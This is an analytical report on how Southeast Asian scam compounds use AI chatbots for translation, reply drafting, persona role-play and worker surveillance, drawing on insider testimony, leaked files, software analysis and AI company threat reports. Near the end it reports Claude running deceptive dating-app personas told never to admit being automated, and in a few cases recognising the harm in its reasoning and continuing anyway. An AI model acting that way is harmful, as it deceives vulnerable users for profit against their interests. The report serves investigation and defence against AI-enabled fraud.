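Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than using an API. We can roughly test this by comparing the cost of the same number of replies from each.

Amerhauser and Thill report a base wage of $300 to $700 a month for workers. If a worker sends one reply a minute and works 26 12-hour shifts a month, they would send 18,720 replies a month.

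The best late-2026 figures for the model's cost come from an experiment on a different scam. In Squire's *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), ten models played a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The same models played the buyers. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents each for both sides. On the seller's side alone, four cheap models (versions of DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM) cost under half a cent per payment obtained, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 13 cents.

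Opus looks expensive on this measure partly because only 25 of its 120 conversations ended in payment. Across all 120, it cost about 2.7 cents per conversation, compared with less than 0.45 cents for the cheap models. If the seller wrote about three messages per conversation, a reply cost 0.9 cents with Opus and at most 0.15 cents with a cheap model.

A romance-baiting reply would cost more because the software has to send the model the persona and much of the earlier conversation every time. The table is based on a guess that this makes each reply five times as expensive.

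| Who writes the 18,720 replies | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Frontline worker, base wage only | $300–$700 |
| Cheap model, short conversations | under $30 |
| Cheap model, long conversations | under $140 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, short conversations | about $170 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, long conversations | about $850 |

On these assumptions, the insiders' claim no longer holds for cheap models and paid workers. A cheap model would cost as much as the lowest wage only if long conversations made each reply more than ten times as expensive. Whether the claim holds for Opus depends on the worker's speed. If a worker sends only one reply every three minutes, the company needs a third as many replies from the model, and the Opus bill falls to about $280.

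The insiders may still have been right when they said this. They were speaking in late 2024 and 2025, when a model good enough to do the job might have cost a company much more. They may also have been thinking of unpaid workers.

The calculation is different for captive workers. Once a company has bought a captive, it has spent the purchase price whether or not it also buys software. Replacing the worker saves only food, a bed and a share of the guards' pay, and the company loses whatever the worker would have earned for it. Switching to a model may therefore be unprofitable, however little the model costs.

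Keeping a captive has an opportunity cost, however, because the company could sell or ransom them instead. At the resale prices that Amerhauser and Thill found, a company can forgo up to $15,000 by keeping a worker whom a chatbot could replace, and UN News (2026) reports that some families paid ransoms of tens of thousands of dollars. If many companies automated at once, resale prices would presumably fall, reducing this opportunity cost.

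Automation looks much more attractive when scam workers are there by choice. Akshit, a trafficked Indian worker, estimated that 40% of the people in his compound were willing workers who earned around $5,000 a month, according to BusinessWorld's *Inside Southeast Asia’s scam compounds* (2026). One man's guess is weak evidence, and the pay figure is probably too high for most workers. But even at $1,500 a month, a willing worker would cost more than Opus does in the table. If volunteers are filling more of the jobs, as Le reports for Cambodia, operators have a growing financial incentive to replace workers.

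Raids also raise the cost of human workers. Cambodia's interior ministry says that authorities have "rescued" hundreds of thousands of scam workers, according to NPR's *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* (2026). That number may well be inflated, but a company that loses its workers has to buy or recruit new ones. If a replacement costs $5,000 and a worker has a 10% chance each year of being lost in a raid, the expected cost is about $42 per worker per month. At a 50% chance it is $208, which would add between 30% and 70% to the base wage. An operation that replaces workers with software has fewer people to lose in a raid. Some compounds, however, can pay to avoid the worst losses. BusinessWorld quotes a source who says that most closures of compounds linked to the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, were not raids, and that the police told the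 operators to leave but keep paying.

Automation also has costs that the table leaves out. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their phishing tool took 260 hours of an engineer's time to develop, or roughly $16,000. That is about $62 for each of the 260 or so frontline workers in the Myanmar division. For a 15-person team, it is more than $1,000 each, and the total is about four times what Ngo Minh Hieu estimates such a team needs to start up. The company also needs someone to watch the conversations, replace banned accounts and step in when a target asks for a video call.

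Once wages, raids and setup costs are included, a company that already holds captives would probably spend least by keeping them and giving them chatbots. The model adds perhaps a few dollars a day to the cost of each worker, who can then carry on more conversations. Schneier and Raghavan wondered whether language models would end the demand for forced scam labour or add to the number of scams. As long as senior staff can absorb the extra handovers, chatbots make each captive more productive and therefore worth more to the company, so cheaper conversation could increase trafficking before it reduces it.

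## Workers' testimony and the software used in compounds

Giving captives chatbots benefits scam companies only if the captives get more done with them. People who have worked in compounds agree that they used chatbots every day. It is harder to establish how much more work they did as a result, because few can compare doing the same job with and without one.

### What 34 insiders said about AI

From late 2024 into 2025, Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews with insiders. All 34 insiders who answered them said ChatGPT was part of daily operations, and 30 mentioned reaching it through a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. Companies feared surveillance by the Chinese government, so they strictly instructed their workers to avoid Chinese models.

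Workers copied text into ChatGPT and pasted the result into the chat with the target. They entered rough drafts or raw translations and asked for a particular style, such as "upper-class professional". They also had the model translate text into languages such as Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish and Italian. To draft replies, they pasted in the target's latest messages or the whole conversation, and the model produced an answer that fitted. An AI specialist at one syndicate said in November 2024 that this saved time and made the scripts "more convincing".

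Gressel and colleagues call all three uses routine, meaning that at least 75% of the 34 reported each one. They call a practice emerging if fewer than 35% reported it. Emerging practices include greetings that a model varies for each target, collections of successful instructions that managers hand out to workers, and trials of parallel chat, where a model writes replies to several targets at once and one worker oversees all the conversations.

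The researchers saw automation increase over the previous year in the contact stage and the early part of trust-building. One insider described a simple version: "We used bots to send greetings. Then real people took over when they replied." No insider reported a system that ran the whole trust-building stage without a human.

The two categories are very wide. With 34 people, "routine" means anything from 26 to 34, and "emerging" means 11 or fewer. It is also unclear whether translation and reply drafting each passed 75%, or only language tools as a group. The difference matters because older software could already translate, but it could not answer a target's story about his divorce. If everyone used software to translate but only half used it to draft replies, the case for a large uplift would be much weaker than if everyone used it for both.

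The categories also count people rather than messages, so a worker who polishes one difficult message a day and a worker who pastes in every message are both daily users.

Unanimity among 34 people would be strong evidence if they were a random sample. The lowest share of users that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is:

lowest plausible share = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 34, the lowest plausible share is about 92%. But people from the same company tend to give the same answer, since one manager's decision applies to the whole office. If the 34 people came from only eight companies and colleagues always agreed, there would be only eight independent observations, and the lowest plausible share would fall to 69%. Gressel and colleagues do not break the 34 down by company or role.

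The sample is also not random, because most of the insiders in the wider study had left and met an aid group. When a manager says that ChatGPT is part of daily operations, that may be true of the company but not of every worker in it. It seems safe to conclude that ChatGPT was common in the compounds by early 2025, but the interviews do not establish that nearly every scam worker used it.

### Duncan Okindo and the free version of ChatGPT

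Okindo, the former worker who wrote to American estate agents, described the daily use of ChatGPT in more detail in Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025). A recruitment agency in Kenya had promised him a customer service job in Bangkok. He said his captors seized him at the airport and took him across the border to KK Park, where he spent four months in a large room with hundreds of other forced labourers. Many of them used the free version of ChatGPT.

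If the free version was good enough, a company could give its workers a chatbot without paying for an API or hiring an engineer, the costs that make full automation unattractive.

Okindo looked for agents on property websites such as Zillow and approached dozens a week, posing as a wealthy investor. As a Kenyan, he probably needed little help with English, but he didn't know how a Texan cattle rancher would talk, so he used ChatGPT for the local expressions. When an agent asked about cryptocurrency or the housing market in a particular town, he copied the question into the chatbot and used the answer. He also used it to come up with new approaches, and said some of them worked even on people who had already lost money to fraud.

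Okindo's bosses set a target of at least two agents a day depositing money, but this doesn't show how many did. If Okindo approached 60 agents in a six-day week, he would have needed 12 of them, or one in five, to deposit money. Few workers probably met the target regularly, and Okindo said that the bosses beat those who fell short and shocked them with electric batons.

Reuters could not verify his whole account. HAART Kenya, an anti-trafficking group involved in his rescue, confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds in early 2025, and the outline of his story matched the accounts that about a dozen other forced labourers had given Reuters. This is good evidence that he was held captive. The best support for his claim that he used ChatGPT comes from two Burmese men who described using it in other compounds.

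One of these men is an especially useful witness because he was forced to work in romance scams both before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. He said the chatbot transformed his work. With AI-generated poems and flirtatious messages, he could court dozens of targets at once, and he thought they trusted him more.

His account is the closest the testimony comes to a measurement of uplift, but he gave no figure for how many people he had courted before. OHCHR's 2023 report, which Gressel and colleagues cite, already described workers who managed dozens of conversations at once. The Burmese man may have gone from ten targets to 40, or from 30 to 40 with less effort. He may also have courted more people without getting money from any more of them.

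### Safeer Koorimannil's 50,000 targets

Koorimannil, who posed as "Ella", smuggled records to the Associated Press, which investigated the technology behind scams with the documentary series Frontline. According to the Associated Press' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), the records show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, including a pastry chef in Turkey, a port officer in Argentina, a building painter in Germany and a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan.

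Koorimannil's native language is Malayalam, spoken mainly in southern India. In the Tai Chang compound, he worked with a program called KT that translated his conversations and monitored his performance, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026). He said he was beaten for poor results, and after about a month he paid 500,000 rupees, or $5,300, for his release. The dates of his captivity are not public, so it is hard to say which AI models the program used at the time.

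If he worked 26 shifts of 12 hours, the figure of 50,000 comes to more than 1,900 people a shift, or one every 22 seconds. Nobody can hold a conversation at that rate, so most of the 50,000 must have been people who received a bulk message, or names on a list.

His estimate that he chatted with over 100 people on a typical shift is more informative. That left him about seven minutes per person to read, think, write and translate, while keeping Ella's story consistent across dozens of profiles. It would be hard to do this for long without software that helped with the writing. However, the figure is self-reported, and some of those conversations may have been only a single greeting.

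His records are better evidence of how many countries one worker could reach. No compound would hire a Georgian speaker to court one dairy farmer in Georgia, or a Kyrgyz speaker to court one sheep farmer, unless it expected many more targets in those countries. With translation software, it could assign both farmers to a worker from Kerala. But Google Translate has covered Georgian and Kyrgyz since at least 2016, so only part of Koorimannil's reach can be due to newer models.

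### Other leaked files

Koorimannil's records were part of a much larger collection. The investigation drew on tens of thousands of leaked files, photographs and videos from scam centres, and on interviews with three dozen current and former scammers from 19 countries (Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*). With that much evidence, one unusual or mistaken witness is less likely to distort the findings than if they relied on a single story. But the evidence came from people willing to leak or talk, so we can't use it to estimate what share of compounds use a given tool.

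WIRED's source in the Boshang compound, who called himself Red Bull, was still inside when he began leaking. Over six months, he sent Andy Greenberg dozens of guides and scripts, along with secret photographs and videos, according to Online Journalism Awards' *He Leaked the Secrets of a Southeast Asian Scam Compound*. He also sent enough information about his bosses to draw an organization chart of the office. Because he sent material as events unfolded, his account depends less on memory than those of people interviewed months after they left.

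Red Bull sent his introductory messages by hand, which fits the finding by Gressel and colleagues that only a minority of insiders had seen a model vary the greetings. Evidence from one compound proves little, but it counts against the idea that software had taken over the contact stage everywhere.

Leaked scripts are weak evidence of AI use because a script looks much the same whether a manager or a chatbot wrote it. One insider told Gressel and colleagues that a supervisor had said the job was much easier with AI writing the scripts, but this is secondhand. If a chatbot saves a manager three days on a manual that 260 people then use for a year, the saving is trivial compared with the time those people work.

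Leaked data from telephone scam operations has a similar gap. 404 Media's *‘AI Call Center Software’ Is Powering a Scam Call Center* described internal data showing that a scam call centre used a commercial program with several AI features, including automatic dialling. It was unclear whether the scammers used any of the AI features.

The largest leak of this kind, 1.9 terabytes, came from two groups of call centres in Israel, Eastern Europe and Georgia. Their staff had persuaded some 32,000 people to "invest" at least $275 million since 2021, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Scam Empire*. These scammers talked to their victims on the phone, so a chatbot that writes good messages would have been of limited use to them. The leak is more useful for showing how much money trained people can take with scripts, telephones and a fake investment platform.

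The most useful leak would include both a compound's chatbot history and the messages its workers sent. Researchers could then see how many messages a model had drafted, how often workers changed them, and whether workers relied on the model more with targets who later paid. No such file seems to have surfaced, but one may exist, because KT records conversations within its platform.

### How C4ADS examined the software

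C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (February 2026) examines the software itself, covering two product families that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. KT Smart Translation, the program from Koorimannil's case, combines a worker's messaging accounts with translation and chatbots. 007TG was a suite of 13 products for finding and managing contacts on social media.

C4ADS worked with Erika Kinetz, the Associated Press reporter who also wrote Koorimannil's story. The software study and the testimony may therefore rest partly on the same interviews, so their agreement on which tools scammers use is not fully independent evidence. The study's analysis of the programs, however, does not depend on anyone's memory.

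The researchers downloaded KT and CloudSeven, the 007TG product for monitoring employees, and unpacked the front-end code, which runs on the user's own computer. They could see which AI services each program can contact, but not what happens on the vendor's servers or how often anyone uses a feature. The front-end code of SCRM Champion, 007TG's messaging product, was encrypted, so they relied on its help pages, which list the services it connects to.

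C4ADS also collected the vendors' websites, domain registrations, Telegram posts and a 2024 job advertisement. Many of these pages later disappeared, so it cites archived copies.

Both vendors described their products as tools for Chinese businesses that want to sell abroad. Such businesses, like scam operations, need to translate messages and keep track of customers. According to Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, the software has both legitimate and illegitimate uses. CloudSeven and SCRM Champion were on sale in Alibaba Cloud's online marketplace.

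C4ADS suspects that the vendors intended their products for criminals, because the vendors hid their own identities and offered features that help users hide theirs. The full report's summary states that the vendors' marketing targets criminals, while the summary on the C4ADS (2026) website adds the word "likely". The more cautious wording seems right, because the share of 007TG's customers who were scammers is unknown. Wallet records do connect 007TG to at least four known scam networks, which took in at least $75 million by unspecified means (AI Incident Database's *Pig-butchering scammers*).

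The languages of KT's menus are a clue to who uses it. The menus come in Chinese, English, Burmese, Nepali, Sinhala, Amharic, Oromo and Mizo, which is spoken in an Indian state bordering Myanmar. KT advertised this as support for employees from many countries. A scam compound with trafficked workers from Ethiopia, India and Nepal would need menus in Amharic, Mizo and Nepali, while a Chinese exporter rarely would, even if it wrote to customers in Amharic.

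### Translation and role-play in KT

KT offers translation into over 100 languages through Google Translate, DeepL, Papago and ChatGPT. C4ADS describes all four as powered by language models. The first three may use them now, but they existed before ChatGPT, and Google Translate alone covered more than 100 languages in 2016. The number of languages is therefore a poor measure of what ChatGPT adds. Its advantage is more likely to be in tone, as the worker who preferred it to Google Translate explained.

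The same services can translate stored conversations into Chinese at any time. C4ADS infers that this allows Chinese-speaking supervisors to follow what their workers write. If so, translation helps with hiring as well as with targets, because a boss who can check chats in any language can buy or recruit the cheapest workers, even if they don't share a language with him. Older translation software could have provided the same benefit if someone had built it into the chat program.

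KT also has four chatbots, which workers can open without leaving a conversation. One reports software faults, one searches the web, one runs on Google's Gemini, and one helps with role-play. Workers can give the role-play chatbot information about a profession, which it stores and uses to suggest replies. C4ADS expects this to help scammers with little education pose as experts.

That inference is reasonable. Okindo did much the same by copying questions into ChatGPT, and a tool that remembers his persona would save him from describing the Alabama soybean farmer each time. But the study does not establish that workers in compounds use the assistant, or that targets find its answers more convincing than a worker's own.

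Some workers may also be unable to use the role-play assistant. All four chatbots appear to answer in Chinese even when the question is in another language. A worker who needs the menus in Oromo would have to translate each suggestion before judging it. The assistant may be more useful to Chinese-speaking staff, including senior operators.

The evidence for which model the assistant uses is weak. C4ADS installed a trial version and asked the chatbot which model it was, and it answered GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Chatbots are often wrong about this, partly because their training text contains many answers by other chatbots. The assistant might use a later OpenAI model or a competitor's. Identifying the model would show which company could cut the scammers off.

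### Suggested replies and surveillance in 007TG

SCRM Champion let a user handle accounts on 15 platforms from one screen. Its assistant could suggest follow-up messages and send automatic replies. According to the help pages, it connected to OpenAI and to Dify, a service for building applications on language models. C4ADS could not check this in the code or identify the models behind it.

The assistant comes closer to automated conversation than anything else in either product family. It can reply to a target without waiting for the worker, which goes beyond the copying and pasting that most insiders described. However, businesses have long used automatic replies for things like opening hours, and a feature that handles a first greeting may fail in the third week of a courtship. It is unknown how many scam companies let the assistant answer targets unsupervised.

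In a 2024 job advertisement, an anonymous client, apparently connected to the vendor 007TG, sought an engineer to build a messaging program with translation by ChatGPT, Google, DeepL and others. The client asked for reverse translation, which C4ADS takes to mean translating a message back into the original language to check it. The client also wanted users to be able to send a text to "customer service" to confirm that the translation was accurate. The client apparently did not trust machine translation enough to leave out these checks.

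The same advertisement asked for a way to see whether a colleague had already talked to a target, and to share contacts with other users. C4ADS notes that this would help scammers pass victims to each other. But any sales department that passes customers between staff needs the same functions, and neither requires a language model.

The evidence that CloudSeven uses AI to monitor employees is more mixed than the summary of the C4ADS report suggests. In the summary, C4ADS says CloudSeven uses more than 20 AI models to produce reports on employees' behaviour. The researchers found more than 20 models and providers in the code, and 007TG advertised AI-generated reports. But a separate program file did the monitoring, and C4ADS could not determine which models, if any, that file used.

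CloudSeven could record working hours and take random screenshots of employees' desktops, neither of which needs AI. The report's summary also lists sentiment analysis as a CloudSeven feature, but the body lists it as one that SCRM Champion advertised. Sentiment analysis estimates from a target's messages whether their mood is changing. A manager could use it to spot a target who is losing interest or a worker who is handling a target badly.

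One supervisor cannot read everything that 12 workers write to 100 people each, but a model could summarize the conversations and pick out the ones that need attention. If the tool works, the company could catch mistakes earlier or employ fewer team leaders. It could also punish workers more systematically. This concern is not just theoretical, since Koorimannil described beatings when his results, which a program tracked, were poor. However, a program can track results by counting messages and deposits, which doesn't require a language model.

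### Switching between models

The list in CloudSeven's code also matters because a user can switch to another provider if one closes their account. It includes American, Chinese and French models, among them Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, as well as companies that host other developers' models. The program can send a request to any of them and return the answer in the same format. Users can also choose between versions of one model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus.

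SCRM Champion had a similar option through Dify, which lets developers switch models without rewriting the rest of the program. Losing access to one company's model only inconveniences a vendor with this setup, and the uplift from any single provider would be close to zero.

007TG may not have tested or paid for all 20 models on the list, because developers can add connections to many models at once by including a ready-made software component. Each connection also works only with a valid account at the provider. If the vendor held those accounts, a provider that found them could cut off all the vendor's customers in one step, at least until the vendor switched. C4ADS recommends that AI companies verify the identity of API customers, which would make replacement accounts harder to get.

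The Associated Press reported that OpenAI banned three accounts for supporting online scams after the AP shared its findings. The ban could have affected thousands of workers if one of the accounts belonged to a vendor, but it would have made almost no difference if all three were workers' personal accounts.

The instruction to avoid Chinese models may also limit the company, because several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and avoiding them leaves fewer substitutes for ChatGPT. But the company feared surveillance, which is not a concern with an open-weight model on its own computers. It may drop the rule once someone there understands this. The workers with free ChatGPT accounts could switch even more easily, by opening a different website.

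007TG no longer exists. In December 2025, it announced that it was closing because hackers had broken into its servers and it could not restore its systems. HiSeven, the Singapore company that C4ADS believes was behind it, also shut down its websites. C4ADS could not establish whether hackers were the real cause. The owners may have feared arrest, since the closure coincided with the collapse of Tudou Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace for the scam industry, and Chinese authorities had recently seized the website of a related program.

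The closure could have shown how much scammers depended on 007TG. If operations that used it contacted fewer people for several months, this would suggest that it was hard to replace, while a recovery within a week would mean that it was not worth much more than competing products. Nobody seems to have measured this, but by 12 December another software company had published an article for former users looking for an alternative, so they probably did not have to wait long for one.

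### What older software already did

Yam Weng Cheong, a Malaysian, founded 007TG in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out. By the end, AI appeared in C4ADS's descriptions of only five of the company's 13 products. The other eight handled tasks involving phone numbers, payment cards, internet addresses, bulk messages and the like. SCRM Champion announced its AI assistant in January 2025, so customers had paid for other functions for most of the company's existence.

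The table compares the main functions of both product families with what scam companies could use before.

| Function | Older tools | What a language model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Google Translate, DeepL, Papago | Better tone and idiom |
| Opening messages | Scripts, bulk messaging | Different wording for each target |
| Replies | Scripts, preset automatic replies | Drafts that respond to what the target wrote |
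| Knowledge for a persona | Manuals, web search, colleagues | Quick answers in the persona's voice |
| Accounts and contact lists | Ordinary sales software | Very little |
| Watching workers | Screenshots, time records, supervisors | Possibly summaries of long or foreign-language chats |

The largest differences are in replies and in the knowledge a persona requires. The testimony is also most specific about these two. Reply drafting was routine among the 34 insiders, and Okindo described how he got his answers about American towns. In the other rows, much of what looks like AI in vendors' advertisements is an older function with a new name.

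Putting everything into one program is itself an improvement. Suppose a worker writes about 500 replies in a 12-hour shift, or one every 86 seconds, spending 30 seconds reading the target's message, 20 copying text to and from a translation website, and 36 writing the reply. These times are invented, but they fit Koorimannil's 100 conversations if he wrote about five messages in each.

If the company buys a chat program with Google Translate built in, the worker no longer needs the 20 seconds of copying and can send about 650 replies a shift. If the program also drafts each reply with a language model, and checking the draft takes ten seconds, the worker can send 1,080. The model's uplift is the increase from 650 to 1,080, or about 65%, because the company could have had the built-in translation without a language model. Together, the two changes more than double the output of the old routine.

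The result depends heavily on how good the drafts are. If the worker spends ten seconds checking each draft and has to rewrite half of them from scratch, at 36 seconds each, the average reply takes 58 seconds. The worker then sends about 745 replies a shift, and the uplift shrinks to around 14%.

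## What AI companies report from their own systems

AI companies can see what scammers typed into a model and what it wrote back, which no leak from a scam compound has revealed. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of their findings in threat reports, which describe misuse that the company found and stopped on its own service. The reports are good evidence of which tasks scammers give to a model, but much poorer evidence of how many scammers use one or how much money it earns them.

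### How a company finds a scam operation

Most of scammers' requests to a model look as innocent as their messages to targets. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, places such requests in a "gray zone". The company's investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges.

AI companies need a lead to find a pattern, and it often comes from outside the company. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes a fake employer that offered high pay for liking social media posts. The scammers texted the offer to what looked like a random set of British mobile numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. WhatsApp supplied the lead for OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which covers a network in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city. An independent researcher alerted Anthropic to a Telegram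 bot for romance scammers, one of the cases in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

The investigators then look for other accounts in the same operation. The companies reveal little about how they do this, presumably because scammers also read the reports. In the "Wrong Number" case, the same fake employers' names kept appearing in different ChatGPT conversations. Investigators read the prompts and answers to work out how the scam runs. They also close the accounts and pass details such as web addresses to other companies and the authorities.

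This process is more likely to find some operations than others. A company that texts thousands of random numbers may text an investigator by chance, while a small team that courts 40 people through dating profiles probably won't. Careless scammers are also easier to catch. One user in a Cambodian network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as their occupation.

### Old scams in new languages

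Translation is the most common use in these cases. The scammers behind the Cambodian accounts in OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) used the model to write some comments under strangers' social media posts, often about golf, to attract men over 40. They more often used it to translate private chats, turning their Chinese drafts into Japanese or English and the target's answers into Chinese. Sometimes they asked for a reply in the voice of a flirty young woman and supplied her name, education, job and hobbies, which usually included a little online investing.

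The "Wrong Number" accounts worked the same way in English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. Few workers in Cambodia speak Kinyarwanda, but Google Translate covered all six languages before ChatGPT came out.

The original text message came from ChatGPT, and the scammers could send it to any number of people. The WhatsApp and Telegram messages that welcomed recruits to the fake job were routine texts that would suit any conversation, and they did not appear to come from ChatGPT. Both details fit the field research, in which workers pasted standard text at the start and needed more help once a target began to answer.

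OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), which covers networks likely based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, describes a Cambodian operation that invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts were discussing investments. One account played the expert, and the others played investors with different amounts of confidence. The scammers had written the whole conversation in advance and translated it from Chinese in one block. The group would look active to a target, but nobody had to type live, and the operation could reuse the conversation.

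Another Cambodian operation used ChatGPT more like the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed. The operation generated detailed biographies for invented investment experts, pasted in what appeared to be targets' messages, and asked the model to continue in character. Interviews with former workers and OpenAI's logs both show that scammers use ChatGPT to draft replies as well as to translate. However, OpenAI found that most requests were for simpler tasks like translation.

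OpenAI has generally found that scammers mostly fit AI into their existing playbooks. Jack Stubbs, its lead scams investigator, called the change "an evolution rather than a revolution" in an interview for Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*. This seems right, but it describes how new the scammers' methods are, not how much AI helps them. If a worker uses a script from 2021 on twice as many targets, the scam operation may take twice as much money without changing its methods. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in concluding that its product has changed little for criminals.

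### ChatGPT in the hands of senior staff

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) follows one scam, "Date Bait", through all three stages. A network that very likely operated from Cambodia used ChatGPT to write advertisements for "Klub Romantis", a fake dating and escort service. It paid to show them on social media to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements linked to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman the visitor wanted, and sent him to Telegram.

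On Telegram, the conversation continued through a mix of human workers using ChatGPT and automated replies through the API. The receptionist grew more romantic and sexual, and directed the target to a dating platform that showed invented clients winning prizes. A "mentor" then took over and led the target through a series of paid "missions", each more expensive than the last. The final demand, which the scammers called the "kill", was for an invented settlement or deposit. They blocked the target after he had paid as much as he could.

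The mentors used ChatGPT to write and translate the messages that pressured targets to pay. Most testimony about AI comes from frontline workers, so this is rare evidence that senior staff use it too. Senior staff's time may limit a company's income, but OpenAI did not report how many targets a mentor handled with or without ChatGPT.

The network also used ChatGPT for daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to them and an estimated "kill" value. A manager can use such a list to assign the best staff to the richest targets. The scammers calculated the values themselves, so the model may only have formatted the table.

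"Date Bait" was a quicker and probably smaller scam than romance-baiting. OpenAI estimates that the scam defrauded hundreds of victims a month, and the scammers' messages suggest that it took in thousands of dollars a day. At 300 victims a month and $5,000 a day, the average victim would have lost $500. In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but it was about $1,200 at the exchange rate of early 2026.

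Small payments make automation less risky for the scammer. If a chatbot's clumsy reply scares off a man who would have paid $500, the operation can replace him with the next person who clicks on its advertisement. The same mistake would be far more expensive after months of courtship.

Some operations also used ChatGPT to forge evidence. In the case OpenAI named "False Witness", scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to earlier frauds. Their most common request was translation, often into "American English" or the style of a lawyer, but they also made fake bar association cards and attorney registration records. The Poipet network produced images of passports, legal notices and a cryptocurrency trading screen. Someone with photo-editing software could already have made all of these, but it would have taken longer.

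### Beds, debts and escape attempts

OpenAI found that a scam centre, very likely in Myanmar, used ChatGPT for ordinary office work, including organizing schedules, drafting announcements, managing accounts, and assigning desks and dormitory places. Some of the centre's operators also asked ChatGPT what criminal penalties people face for running online scams.

Most of this helps little, since a spreadsheet can handle tasks such as assigning beds. Translation between bosses and workers probably helps more. The "Date Bait" network used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. C4ADS had inferred from the KT software that companies could manage workers this way, and OpenAI's records confirm that at least one did.

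The Poipet records contain the clearest signs of forced labour. Users generated advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals, accommodation and work permits. They kept lists of workers' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances, but the lists closely match how survivors describe debt bondage.

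An AI company could learn about captives whom aid groups have not reached. Banning the scam operation's accounts does not directly help these people, and it leaves the company unable to see what happens to them. Whether they get help then depends on whether the police act on the company's information. OpenAI shared details of the Poipet network with the authorities but mentions no rescues in its account of the case.

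### When the model carries on the conversation

The Telegram bot that Anthropic investigated in 2025 wrote messages for scammers to send. It gave them access to several AI models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning the one with the most emotional intelligence. The bot helped users in several languages with different stages of a romance scam, and made or improved images for their profiles. According to Anthropic, the bot had over 10,000 users a month.

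If all the bot's users had been compound workers, they would have made up about 3% of the workforce that OHCHR estimates. Some were probably lone scammers or curious visitors, and Anthropic does not report how many chose Claude. Banning the bot's owner, like banning a vendor of compound software, affects every user until the owner connects another model.

In a later case, the model itself chatted with the targets. A Chinese app studio, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 people talked to more than 4,700 personas run by Claude. The personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages.

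A frontline worker who sends one reply a minute during twelve 12-hour shifts writes 8,640 replies in two weeks. At that rate, the studio would have needed about 270 people to type 2.36 million messages, slightly more than the whole front line of the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped. If the total includes the users' own messages, the studio would have needed closer to 140.

On the apps, users in the United States swiped through a feed in which about three in four profiles were AI personas and the rest were real people. Users had an allowance of messages and matches, and paid for more with coins bought in the app. The studio instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated, to deflect requests for photographs or video calls, and to take each user through a fixed series of conversational stages. Other software generated fake likes and visitors, played recorded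 video when no real person was available, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

The real people were gig workers, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They made the apps look authentic by doing what Claude could not. They wrote little themselves, because a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and they tapped one.

GTG-15001 went beyond anything the insiders described to Gressel and colleagues. Models kept up conversations with thousands of people for at least two weeks, and some of these people took the personas seriously enough to tell them about a serious illness or acute distress.

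But the studio had an easier task than a scam compound. Its users had installed a dating app to talk to someone, so it did not have to win over strangers with a wrong-number text. It also controlled the app, so no dating site could ban its personas. Most importantly, it earned money by keeping people chatting and never had to persuade them to send their savings to a trading platform. Anthropic published no figures on how much users paid or how many became suspicious.

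The small payments may still have covered the cost of the conversations. At the prices estimated earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, 2.36 million replies would cost between $21,000 and $106,000, or roughly $1 to $4 per user. The studio may have paid a different price, since it bought access through Chinese resellers and may have used a cheaper Claude model, but either way an average of a few dollars in coins per user would have been enough.

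Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. In a few cases, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and continued anyway. More useful evidence came from the accounts, which showed that the studio relied on resellers and many throwaway organizations. Anthropic banned these and told Apple, Google and the other AI developers what it had found.

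### What social media companies see and share

Social media companies see a different part of a scam: the false profiles, the advertisements and some of the people they reach. They also publish totals of a kind that AI companies do not. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) reports that in 2025 the company removed 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts associated with scam centres and over 159 million scam advertisements.

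If the industry has 300,000 workers, that is about 36 accounts per worker in a year, or three a month. But many of the accounts may never have contacted anyone. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell or use once they were old enough to look genuine.

Meta finds that AI-generated content is now close to standard in many of the threats it tracks, including scams, but that human, technical and organizational bottlenecks, including Meta's own defences, still prevent full automation. Meta's systems check an account's behaviour as well as its text, so a scammer who writes perfect English can still lose the account. Meta is not a neutral judge of its own defences, but a chatbot does not make accounts last longer. The report gives no figure for the share of scam accounts that use AI.

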